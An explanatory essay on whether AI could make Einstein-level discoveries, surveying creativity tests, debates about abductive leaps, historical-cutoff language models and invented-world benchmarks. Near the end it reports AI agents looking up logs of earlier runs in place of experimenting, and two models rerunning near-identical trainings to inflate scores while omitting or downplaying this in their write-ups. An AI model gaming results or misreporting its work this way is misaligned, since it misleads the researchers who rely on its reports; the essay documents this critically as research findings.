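In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's proposed mechanical computer had "no pretensions to *originate* anything" and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci turned her remark into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), because they thought Turing's game rewarded tricksters. A program passes if it produces something and neither its designer nor anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it did so. The program must also be able to repeat the process, so a hardware fault doesn't count.

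The main weakness is the word "explain". Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that no machine could ever pass, since anyone able to build the program could explain its output given enough time. For a program that learns, they could work out what data it would have needed. But on a stricter reading of "explain", today's language models pass constantly, because no engineer can trace a particular sentence through billions of adjustable numbers. Even a dull sentence would pass, since the conditions don't require the output to be good.

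Riedl's own test replaces the designer with a judge, who names a type of work and a list of requirements. His example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and she saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine passes if the judge agrees that the result is a story and meets every requirement. A referee who knows the art form can veto requests that an average person couldn't meet. To compare machines, each judge starts with one requirement and adds another in each round until the machine fails. The machine's score is the average number of rounds it passes, so four rounds with one judge and eight with another would give it a six.

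Riedl argued that writing stories requires common sense, planning and an understanding of other minds, so the test would also measure intelligence. No story-writing program could pass it in 2014. A current chatbot can write the story about the cat in seconds, but Riedl asked only for work at the level of an unskilled amateur and told judges to ignore its beauty. The test therefore measures how well a machine follows unusual instructions rather than how good its stories are.

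The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) notes a more practical drawback, the massive amount of human work the test needs. Riedl also set no pass mark and acknowledged that counting requirements is a rough guide to difficulty. Ten easy requirements may be simpler to meet than two that conflict, as in a request for a funny story in which nothing happens.

### People and models on the same tasks

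Psychologists use simpler tests of creativity, such as the Alternate Uses Task, in which people think of unusual uses for an object like a brick and researchers score how far the answers stray from the obvious. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reviewed comparisons on such tests and found that language models beat the average person in most of them, by about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.5 puts the average model ahead of about 69% of people, and a gap of 2.6 puts it ahead of more than 99%. The highest-scoring people still did better than the models.

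Some of this advantage comes from how researchers run the test. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* repeated an earlier comparison and then gave people better instructions and more time. The machines kept their lead on average, but their lead on each participant's best answer was no longer significant. The best answer arguably matters more, because an inventor needs only one good idea.

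How original a model's work looks also depends on how many of its outputs are compared. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 9,198 people and 215,542 model responses on a task that asks for words as unrelated to each other as possible. People scored slightly higher. In other work on the same task, more than 90% of the models' lists included "ocean". A list containing "ocean" may score well by itself, but it looks much less original beside a hundred others when most of them contain the same word.

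In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested this collective variety. Native and non-native speakers of English wrote metaphors on four topics. Some worked alone, some received ideas from an AI, and others thought of their own metaphor and had the AI polish the explanation. The researchers represented each metaphor's meaning as a list of numbers and measured how similar it was to the average of the others, with 1 for identical meanings.

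Native speakers who worked alone scored 0.42 and non-native speakers 0.40, where a lower score means more varied metaphors. With ideas from the AI, the scores rose to 0.46 and 0.45. With help only on the explanation, the metaphors stayed about as varied as before. Independent judges gave higher ratings to individual writers who had received AI ideas, so each writer had a reason to accept them even though they made the group's metaphors more alike.

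The researchers also tried replacing the writers with AI. They gave three models each participant's age, education, first language and other details, and asked them to write as that person. The most varied set, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, was 75% as varied as the writing of people who worked alone. Having the models write in the participants' native languages increased variety somewhat. Turning up the randomness also helped, but the only setting that increased variety much more turned one in seven of GPT-4o mini's words into gibberish. None of the three models was among the strongest of late 2026, so newer ones might do better.

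Patel and colleagues found no sign that answers from different companies' models are becoming more varied. They gave the same open-ended questions to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance between different companies' answers fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to under 0.40 among the latest. On 100 requests from real users, it fell only slightly, from 0.34 to just above 0.32. Each model answered each question once, and the researchers didn't control for length or layout, so part of the drop may come from chatbots now formatting their lists alike.

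Claims that models give similar answers can also be overstated. One much-discussed study asked 25 models for metaphors about time and reported that the answers formed just two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 models on 12 topics and found more than two clusters every time. It also argues that the earlier study compared answers to one question with answers to different questions, a standard by which any two metaphors about time will look similar. Dong and Yakura avoid this problem by comparing models with people on the same topics. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) made the same kind of comparison for fiction and found that stories from ten models resembled each other more than human stories did.

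So a model can beat most individuals on a creativity test even though a thousand copies of it produce far fewer distinct ideas than a thousand people. This limits the usefulness of such models for discovery, where progress often depends on somebody trying what nobody else would. The lack of variety is weaker evidence about whether a single machine can have a great idea.

### Induction, deduction and the jump

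In *LLMs can’t jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that great scientific ideas need a kind of reasoning that language models lack. Zahavy starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to a friend. In the diagram, a line jumps from sense experience up to a set of axioms, and logic then leads from the axioms down to statements that people can check.

Zahavy sorts reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion, provided its premises are true. Someone who knows that a tripped fuse cuts the power to the kitchen light, and sees that the fuse has tripped, can deduce that the light won't work. Someone who notices over many evenings that the light fails whenever the oven and kettle are both on can conclude by induction that the two together overload the circuit. Abduction starts from a surprising fact, such as the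 dead light, and invents a possible explanation, such as a tripped fuse.

Induction could hardly have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory of gravity fitted the data so well. The only known anomaly was a tiny drift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A program designed to reduce errors would have had almost none to reduce, and adding a planet was a much smaller change than revising the theory of space and time.

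In 1907 Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity, which he later called the happiest thought of his life. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor reaches them all at once, so they seem to fall together whatever they are made of. Objects on Earth also fall together, which Newton's theory described but did not explain. Einstein's abductive step was to guess that gravity and acceleration are the same thing within a small region, an idea now called the equivalence principle.

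From there, Einstein could proceed by deduction. As light crosses the accelerating box, the floor rises, so the light's path seems to bend. Gravity must therefore bend light too. Einstein didn't find the full equations until November 1915. He and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had come very close by 1913 but rejected the right approach because they wrongly believed it contradicted Newton's law in ordinary conditions. Zahavy thinks a modern AI that started with Einstein's principles could plausibly have done this deductive work, and might have caught the mistake.

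Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of the earlier step. Einstein said that words played no role in his thinking, and Zahavy thinks he imagined how acceleration and gravity feel. A language model can use those words but has never felt either. Zahavy proposes giving the AI a world model it can act in, where it could cut the cable of an imaginary lift and observe what happens.

The history supports his point about induction, but "structurally incapable" is stronger than the evidence supports. Zahavy ran no experiment, and Einstein's account of his own mind doesn't show that everyone must do it the same way. Zahavy also says that ARC puzzles require an abductive leap, since they give too few examples for statistics and no rules to deduce from. But the best models now solve nearly all the original ones. His remaining argument is that physics needs leaps grounded in bodily experience,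 but models have already learned more about the physical world from text and video than Hassabis expected.

### Good students and useful predictions

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, blames training. He recalls getting top marks at school and then becoming a mediocre researcher. He could predict what examiners wanted, but he found it very hard to question what he had learned. He thinks AI companies are building the same kind of student and will end up with "a country of yes-men on servers".

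Wolf's example of a real breakthrough is Copernicus, who proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun despite everything he had been taught, which Wolf calls his training data. Wolf thinks AlphaGo's move 37 falls short of this because it was an excellent answer to a problem already defined by the rules of Go. In his view, an Einstein of Go would have invented the game, a standard that Hassabis also uses. Wolf would test for this kind of creativity by giving a model the background to a recent discovery it can't know about and seeing whether it asks the right questions.

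His diagnosis leaves more room for progress than Zahavy's. If models conform because their makers reward agreeable answers, different rewards might make them less conformist without any change to how they work. He also wrote that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts, but they did so within about 15 months.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) describe that result in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* but still see something missing. They divide discoveries in physics into new solutions or predictions (category A), new laws or equations (category B), and new principles or mathematical frameworks (category C). Physics moved roughly from prediction to understanding. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from cycles without knowing any laws of motion, Kepler found equations for planetary orbits, and Newton found principles from which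 Kepler's equations follow.

AI, they argue, has instead moved away from explicit theories. Early programs such as BACON, from the 1970s, searched data for equations, while the most celebrated recent systems, such as AlphaFold and the weather forecaster GraphCast, predict extremely well but offer no theory. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta describes a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the orbits accurately but had learned a patchwork of regularities, with nothing that corresponded to gravity.

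The reversal depends partly on which examples one picks. Shalyt and colleagues put new formulas for particle collisions, which language models helped find in early 2026, in category B, and they accept that people build predictors because predictors are useful. Their stronger finding is that no AI had made a category C discovery by July 2026. But physicists make few such discoveries in a century, and AI systems have been capable researchers for only a year or two, so the absence of such discoveries is modest evidence that AI can't make them.

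Shalyt and colleagues think the missing ingredient is judgement, whereas Zahavy thinks it is creativity. They argue that novel ideas are easy to find in a large enough space of possibilities, and that the rare skill is judging which strange idea deserves ten years of work. Great physicists seldom write down how they make that judgement, so models have little to learn it from.

### Search on a larger scale

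The opposing view is that a great idea comes from the same processes as a small one, with more knowledge and more attempts. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, writes that creativity is part of normal intelligence, and that AI can model all three kinds of creativity she identifies. Minsky's account of genius as a rare mix of common qualities also fits this view.

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) describes the method behind both AlphaGo and AlphaFold as a search guided by a learned model. If the method is general enough, it could also search for physical principles. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned chess from the rules alone and reached superhuman strength within a day. Its style was so original that the grandmaster Peter Heine Nielsen compared it to a superior species landing on Earth.

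Djajadikerta replies that the rules of chess define a win, whereas science often has no equivalent test of success. In 1905 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had a theory that explained the known experiments about as well as Einstein's did, while keeping the ether, the invisible medium that light was thought to travel through. A search that scored theories by their fit to the data would have rated the two about equally. Simplicity isn't a reliable score either, since J.J. Thomson's picture of the atom as a ball of positive charge dotted with electrons was simple but wrong.

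This objection makes the disagreement clearer than the word "jump" does. Both sides can agree that a machine could generate Einstein's principle among a billion guesses, but not that it could recognise which guess was good. Boden's picture-making programs had the same problem. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that an AI could propose temporary axioms, work out their consequences, and treat each contradiction as an error to correct. Einstein's dissatisfaction with Newton began with such a conflict, between a force that acts instantly at a distance and the field theories of electromagnetism. If the method worked, it would show that the jump is a form of search.

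### Observations that would separate the two views

Results from 2026 settled the easier part of the dispute by showing that models can combine ideas in surprising and valuable ways, and can contradict an eminent mathematician when he is wrong. An internal OpenAI model used techniques from two different fields to disprove Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain algebraic formulas can be reversed. Mathematicians couldn't at first see why the construction worked, but they later reverse-engineered and generalised it. Shalyt and colleagues cite both results as evidence against any fundamental limit on AI creativity. Some of the AI proofs from that autumn also needed new constructions.

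These results favour the search view but don't settle the question, because mathematicians had already posed the problems and a proof can be checked. Wolf predicted in 2025 that AI would soon find a proof more elegant than the best human ones, and said this wouldn't change his mind. A link between distant fields would impress him if it opened a new area of research. The unit-distance disproof linked distant fields, but it is too early to know whether it will open a new area.

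Shalyt and colleagues propose testing AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws, where a system would have to invent a simple theory and couldn't have read the answer beforehand. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a very small version of this, and GPT-6 Astra worked out their rules in fewer moves than most people need. But people designed those rules using familiar ideas about objects and space. A harder version would use laws that no existing concept fits, so the system would have to invent new concepts. Nobody seems to have tried this with the models of late 2026.

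To test Zahavy's claim, researchers could give two copies of a model the same physics texts from before 1907, and also give one copy a simulator where it could drop things and accelerate boxes. If only the copy with the simulator proposed the equivalence principle, he would have good evidence that physical experience matters. If the text-only copy proposed it too, his claim about structure would be wrong.

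On the Alternate Uses Task, newer and larger models have given less varied answers, the opposite of what we would expect if scale alone brought creativity. A search can make up for this by trying far more ideas, but only if it includes a way to pick out the ones worth keeping.

Researchers could also test that judgement by itself. They could take a model with an early knowledge cutoff, show it a mixed list of research questions from that time, and ask which would be most fruitful over the next decade. If the model chose better than specialists who answered the same question at the time, it would have some of the judgement that Shalyt and colleagues consider missing.

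## Can an AI rediscover relativity from what was known before Einstein?

No AI has rediscovered relativity using only what was known before Einstein. A few researchers have trained language models on old books and newspapers to see how close the models come. These models are far smaller than the ones behind today's chatbots, so their failures are weak evidence about what a strong model could do. The test is also hard to run fairly, because relativity has been famous for a century and traces of it turn up in unexpected places.

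### A protocol for the test

When Hassabis proposed the Einstein test, he specified little more than a cutoff date and a target. David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld published a fuller protocol in *Communications of the ACM* in May 2026.

The developers first submit their system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts chooses the breakthrough only after that, so the developers can't tune the system to it. The committee collects everything people knew before the breakthrough, removes anything later, and hands the collection over for training. The testers also check that the system has learned from nothing else.

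Next, the testers tell the system which problems puzzled scientists of the period, without hinting at the clue that turned out to matter. The system can then request experiments from a team of experts, who act as its research assistants. They supply the data if people of the time had it or could have obtained it. If not, they say so, and the system may design a different experiment.

The attempt ends when the system announces a solution or gives up. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or better than it.

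Einstein might have failed under these rules. An attempt also ends if the system insists on a wrong answer, and the theory of gravity he published with Grossmann in 1913 had the wrong equations. A fairer rule would let a system find and correct its mistake after publishing, then continue.

Producing equivalent equations is also too easy a standard for special relativity. Lorentz had nearly all the equations by 1904, but he kept the ether. Einstein derived them from the principles that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for everyone in steady motion. A system that reproduced Lorentz's equations and kept the ether might pass without finding what physicists most admire in Einstein's version, so judges would have to assess the explanation as well as the equations.

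The protocol would also be expensive, because each breakthrough has its own cutoff and so needs a system trained from scratch. Benrimoh and colleagues leave open how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce and how much time and computing power it may use.

They also propose a forward-looking version, in which a system gets all of today's knowledge and has to make a new breakthrough in a chosen field. They expect success with past discoveries to predict success with new ones. That is plausible but untested, and rediscovery is easier in at least one respect, because the examiners know the problem has a solution, while nobody can be sure of that in live research.

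### What Einstein had in 1911, and what he lacked

The best-known version of the test uses a cutoff of 1911, when Einstein already had several pieces of general relativity. He had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1908 the mathematician Hermann Minkowski had recast it as a geometry of four-dimensional spacetime. In June 1911 Einstein used the equivalence principle to predict that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

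Astronomers had measured that Mercury's orbit drifted about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted. Riemann had founded the mathematics of curved spaces in the 1850s, and by 1901 Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had published a practical way to calculate with it.

Einstein had not yet connected these pieces into a view of gravity as the curvature of spacetime. Newton's theory describes gravity with one number at each point in space, whereas general relativity needs ten, and Einstein still lacked the equations that relate those ten numbers to matter. His 1911 prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight accounted for the slowing of clocks near the Sun but not for the curvature of space, so it was half the correct value of about 1.7 arcseconds.

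These numbers would help grade a machine's answer. A theory that gives 43 arcseconds for Mercury and 1.7 for starlight, with nothing adjusted to fit, is almost certainly general relativity or something very close to it.

A machine that passed the test with a 1911 cutoff would have done something extraordinary, but its success wouldn't refute Zahavy's claim that language models can't make Einstein's jump. The jump he means is the equivalence principle, which a complete library of 1911 already contains, and he accepts that a model could plausibly do the rest.

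### How the answer leaks in

A model can learn the answer from text that only looks old. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and publishers reissue old works with new introductions and footnotes. For example, a catalogue may list a 1930s edition of Newton under an eighteenth-century date, even though it contains an editor's note about Einstein.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe how hard such leaks are to stop. They trained a model called talkie on English text from before 1931, after filtering out documents with phrases that didn't belong to the period. An early version still named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws from his New Deal. The larger released version contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, which summarises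 a feature in *Nature*, adds that talkie could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

Modern knowledge can also enter when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's answers, and finished with practice conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The ratings for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but an earlier version began answering in lists like a modern website. This would be a serious problem in an Einstein test, because a judge trained on modern text may give higher ratings to answers that lean towards relativity, and thousands of such ratings could teach the model the theory.

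*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for later text leaking into a model's training data, using questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A model that can answer questions about events after its cutoff has probably seen later text. Failing them doesn't rule out a leak, because the model may have read a fact and be unable to recall it. A modern model chose the events and marked the answers, which biases the list towards things modern models know. Questions about general history are also only a rough check for leaked physics, since a model could fail every question about later events and still have read one page on curved spacetime.

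### Clues chosen with hindsight

Even if the system's library contains no later knowledge, the examiners know the answer, and their question may reveal part of it. Benrimoh and colleagues warn against this, but one of their own examples has the same problem. For special relativity, they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. No experiment had shown this before 1905, and it is one of the theory's main predictions, so the question contains part of the answer.

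Physicists in 1904 had many puzzles and no way to know which would matter. Radium gave off heat from an unknown source, and Mercury's orbit shifted more than Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Some of the puzzles weren't real. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and many other scientists reported seeing it before it turned out not to exist.

The most famous clue to relativity is Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment. They split a beam of light along two perpendicular paths and brought it back together. If the Earth was moving through the ether, the two halves should have taken slightly different times, but they didn't find the difference they expected. As Djajadikerta recounts, many physicists concluded that the ether's effects must be hidden somehow. Lorentz suggested that objects shorten in the direction they travel, which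 would cancel the expected difference.

A prompt that singles out the Michelson-Morley experiment gives the machine a hint about where to look. The experiment may not have been the clue that mattered most to Einstein, whose 1905 paper opens with a magnet and an electrical conductor and never mentions Michelson or Morley by name. A neutral prompt would list all the puzzles of the day, including N-rays.

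Hindsight also affects how the test is graded. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström worked out a simpler theory of gravity that was compatible with special relativity. It didn't explain the drift in Mercury's orbit, and it predicted that gravity wouldn't bend starlight, which astronomers couldn't check until the eclipse of 1919. A machine given a 1911 library that arrived at Nordström's theory would have failed the Einstein test, even though it had done excellent physics for its time.

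### Too little old text

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta trained Llama 3.1, one of the models that passed the Turing test, on about 15 trillion of them. Levine and colleagues trained talkie on 260 billion tokens and estimate that they could collect well over a trillion. They think that would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which often made mistakes in school mathematics. A cutoff of 1911 would leave fewer tokens than they expect to collect.

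Much of the old text also contains transcription errors. Every page from before 1931 comes from a scan, and older software often misreads the letters. It left one passage of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* barely readable, full of stray symbols. In controlled experiments, a model trained on such scans achieved 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes contaminates the text with modern facts.

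Training text is even scarcer for relativity because the models built so far were trained mainly on English, while Einstein, Max Planck and Minkowski published their main work in German. Henri Poincaré, who came close to special relativity, wrote in French. A model trained only on English lacks most of the papers that Einstein was responding to.

### The attempts so far

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has made the most direct attempt. His model, Machina Mirabilis, has about 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. According to 张, he described to the model phenomena that people could already observe at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it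 the lift thought experiment that led Einstein towards general relativity.

The model occasionally produced a suggestive answer. On the photoelectric effect, it proposed that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses. This resembles half of Einstein's 1905 idea, that light comes in packets. Einstein also tied the energy of each packet to the light's colour, which explains why faint violet light can free electrons from a metal when bright red light can't. Most of the time the model failed, imitating the physics writing of its period and showing little grasp of how the phenomena were related.

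Hla supplied the lift, which gave the model much of the step that Zahavy considers the hardest. This hint would have made a success less meaningful, and it makes the failure slightly more meaningful because the model couldn't use it.

Hla later trained a version on text up to 1905, just before Einstein's paper on special relativity. The model's page, *GPT-1905*, notes that its knowledge includes Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron. The table compares these models with talkie and the largest version of Llama 3.1.

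| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | about 3.3 billion | about 22 billion tokens | 1900 |
| GPT-1905 | 3.29 billion | about 40 billion tokens | 1905 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | end of 1930 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | about 15 trillion tokens | 2023 |

Talkie can't take the Einstein test, because relativity was well known by 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for photocopying.

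So far they have published results on a simpler task. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example Python programs and asked for new ones, with 100 tries at each problem. The models did far worse than similar models trained on web text, and all their correct answers were single lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, they gave talkie a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the program that decodes the message. It only had to change a plus sign to a minus, but it apparently inferred that decoding reverses encoding.

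The group also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Surprise increased for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Foresight might explain why the increase was slower for the 1930s and 1940s, but leaked knowledge probably contributed, because talkie had picked up facts about those decades.

### Small models or a bad method?

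Machina Mirabilis had less than 1/100 as many parameters as the largest Llama 3.1 model and about 1/700 as much training text. A modern model that small would probably struggle to derive anything difficult in physics, even results it had read about. Most educated people in 1900 would also have failed the test Machina Mirabilis was given. Its failure therefore can't show that language models lack a special ability that Einstein had.

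An ordinary physics exam would help tell the two explanations apart. Researchers could keep a set of Cambridge exam papers from the 1890s out of the training text, then test the model on them. If it can't answer the questions, it isn't yet a competent physicist by the standards of that time, and nobody should expect it to rediscover relativity.

Levine and colleagues have already built another control, a "modern twin" of talkie that has the same design and was trained with the same amount of computing, but on today's web. The twin does better on standard tests, though removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The two models are about equal at understanding language and handling numbers. Researchers could ask both to invent a photocopier from basic physics. If the twin also failed, although its training data covers photocopiers, the likely cause would be the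 size of the models.

A series of larger models would be even more informative. The Python scores are rising slowly with model size, and if answers about relativity also improved, the early failures would look temporary. Developers could also train these models to reason on mathematical problems with checkable answers, as they do with modern models, since many of those problems have nothing to do with relativity. This might produce a model that reasons much better, even though it learned from the same historical texts.

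The method has limits that larger datasets and models will not remove. A larger collection of old text is harder to check for leaks of later knowledge, and a more capable model can infer more from any that remain. If a strong model did produce general relativity, sceptics would search its training data for leaks that could explain the result.

### Leaving out human writing

Yin (2024), in *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist*, took the worry about leaks to its logical end. A discovery such as the Earth's orbit round the Sun has become common sense and left traces all over human writing, so nobody could remove them all. Yin would therefore keep the system away from human writing altogether and give it only mathematical tools and a source of data. The seven tests ask it to find:

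- Kepler's laws, and the fact that the planets orbit the Sun, from positions in the night sky
- the laws of inertia and of falling, from experiments in the video game Minecraft
- the equation that governs a vibrating string
- Maxwell's equations, from a simulation of electricity and magnetism
- a way to solve differential equations numerically that is at least as accurate as a standard method of about 1900
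- Huffman coding, which saves space by giving common characters shorter codes
- a method of sorting a list of *n* numbers in a time that grows roughly as *n* log *n*

Yin thinks a system that passed most of these tests would be well on the way to becoming a scientist. Yin left out chemistry, biology and geology because they require physical experiments or have too little data.

These tests deal with contamination by ruling out every language model, which makes them a poor gauge of the systems people use. They also leave out the existing knowledge that every scientist has had. Einstein read Lorentz and learned calculus at school, while Yin's system has to invent calculus to describe a string.

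The simulated settings can mislead as well. Yin's sample program for Minecraft puts a block of stone in the air and checks on it a second later. Stone blocks in that game stay where they are put, so an AI that observed this would conclude that stone doesn't fall.

### Disguised discoveries

Another approach is to disguise the problem and give it to today's strongest models, which have already read about relativity. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms and ask the model to reconstruct the solution. This is far cheaper than training a model on old text, and it works with any model. But a success counts as rediscovery only if the model hasn't recognised the discovery behind the puzzle.

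*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model pairs of explanations for the same evidence and asked which explanation in each pair was a real reinterpretation. One pair set relativity against Lorentz's ether. Another attributed the faintness of distant exploding stars either to dark energy, which speeds up the expansion of the universe, or to grey dust. A third concerned quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an orderly pattern that never repeats. The researchers invented two more pairs.

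The model saw each pair 12 times with the real names, 12 times with arbitrary names, and 12 times with arbitrary names and no figures for how well each explanation fitted the data. Guessing would give 50%.

| Episode | Real names | Disguised | Disguised, no figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
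| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All | 87% | 48% | 53% |

When the puzzles were disguised, the model could only guess on everything except relativity. Relativity's equations contain the factor 1/√(1 − *v*²), which is recognisable even when the variables are renamed. Relativity is therefore an especially bad choice for a disguised test unless the puzzle also hides the mathematics.

Memory can't be the whole reason the real names helped. The model had never read about the invented episodes, yet it was right 83% of the time when they had meaningful names and 25% when they didn't. Ordinary words evidently carry information that helps with reasoning, and disguising a puzzle removes that information as well as the cues for recalling the answer. A model may therefore fail a disguised puzzle because it can no longer recall the answer or because the problem has become harder to follow.

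### Invented worlds

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds for which staff at the British research funding agency made up the laws of nature, so an AI can't have already learned them from its training data. The worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules that would be completely atypical on Earth, and between three and six instruments for experiments. ARIA keeps the details secret so that they don't end up in training data.

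Albert, the system that explores these worlds, is a language model working in several roles. As the "explorer", it makes the first observations. The "theorist" then proposes hypotheses and experiments, the "director" picks one, and the "technician" carries it out. This repeats until the director is satisfied or 24 hours have passed. Other models then count how many of the rules appear in the final theory.

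GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the world of cause and effect. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule of cause and effect but only two in chemistry. In physics, ecology and genetics, neither model found more than three of the five, and there were some rules that no model found. ARIA's chart shows scores rising steeply in the six months to June 2026, and labs have released much stronger models since.

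The scoring is generous. ARIA gives each model three attempts in each world and counts only the best. A model that solved a world on one attempt in five would have almost an even chance of appearing to have mastered it. ARIA also doesn't penalize wrong rules, so a system could raise its score by submitting a long list of guesses.

Leaks were a problem even here. In early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments, so ARIA had to isolate the runs from each other.

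Despite these flaws, Albert is good evidence that language models can design experiments and find rules they have never read about. It is weaker evidence that they could rediscover relativity. In these worlds, a system searches for about five rules, using instruments that respond to them. Einstein had almost no new data to explain, and he had to give up an assumption when nobody had listed that as a possibility.

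### Findings the models had not seen

Researchers can also test an existing model on a discovery made after its cutoff. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) do this with small discoveries in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They train models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, or DNA sequence changes that would alter gene activity. A proposal counts only if it exactly matches a result from after the model's cutoff.

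They found that models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. A standard result in statistics helps explain why. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once indicates how much remains unseen. A model that has learned this assigns some probability to statements it has never read, and any discovery has to be among those statements.

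So do its false statements. If a fraction *g* of the model's plausible new statements are true, then

discoveries ÷ plausible falsehoods = *g* ÷ (1 − *g*)

When *g* is one in ten, the model makes nine errors for every discovery, so anyone who reports a machine's best guess should also report how many other guesses it made. The "separate pulses" of Machina Mirabilis would be impressive as the model's first answer, but much less so as the best of several hundred.

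Predicting a formula is very different from carrying out a research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test by the research group Epoch AI. The target was SDPO, a recent method of training language models in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper that introduced it. Each got 3,000 hours of specialised processor time, but no internet access, and had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one.

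On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after the researchers corrected for this. Even this smaller improvement seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Their own working shows they knew this was misleading. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

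The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but both still fell short of its results. Fable 5 fell short even when the researchers gave it the paper's text. Part of the difficulty was therefore implementing the idea, which makes the result a poor guide to the Einstein test, because relativity required very little engineering. This kind of test also goes out of date quickly, since models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper existed before the researchers had finished writing.

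Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by using two papers that were not yet public. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then marked the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

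Both authors rejected it, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering without help, and its first ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. But it dismissed those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. It abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours, never changed course after that, and finished with more than half of its budget for model use unspent.

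The human reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. But the agent had sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and none recommended acceptance. The agent usually responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same faults.

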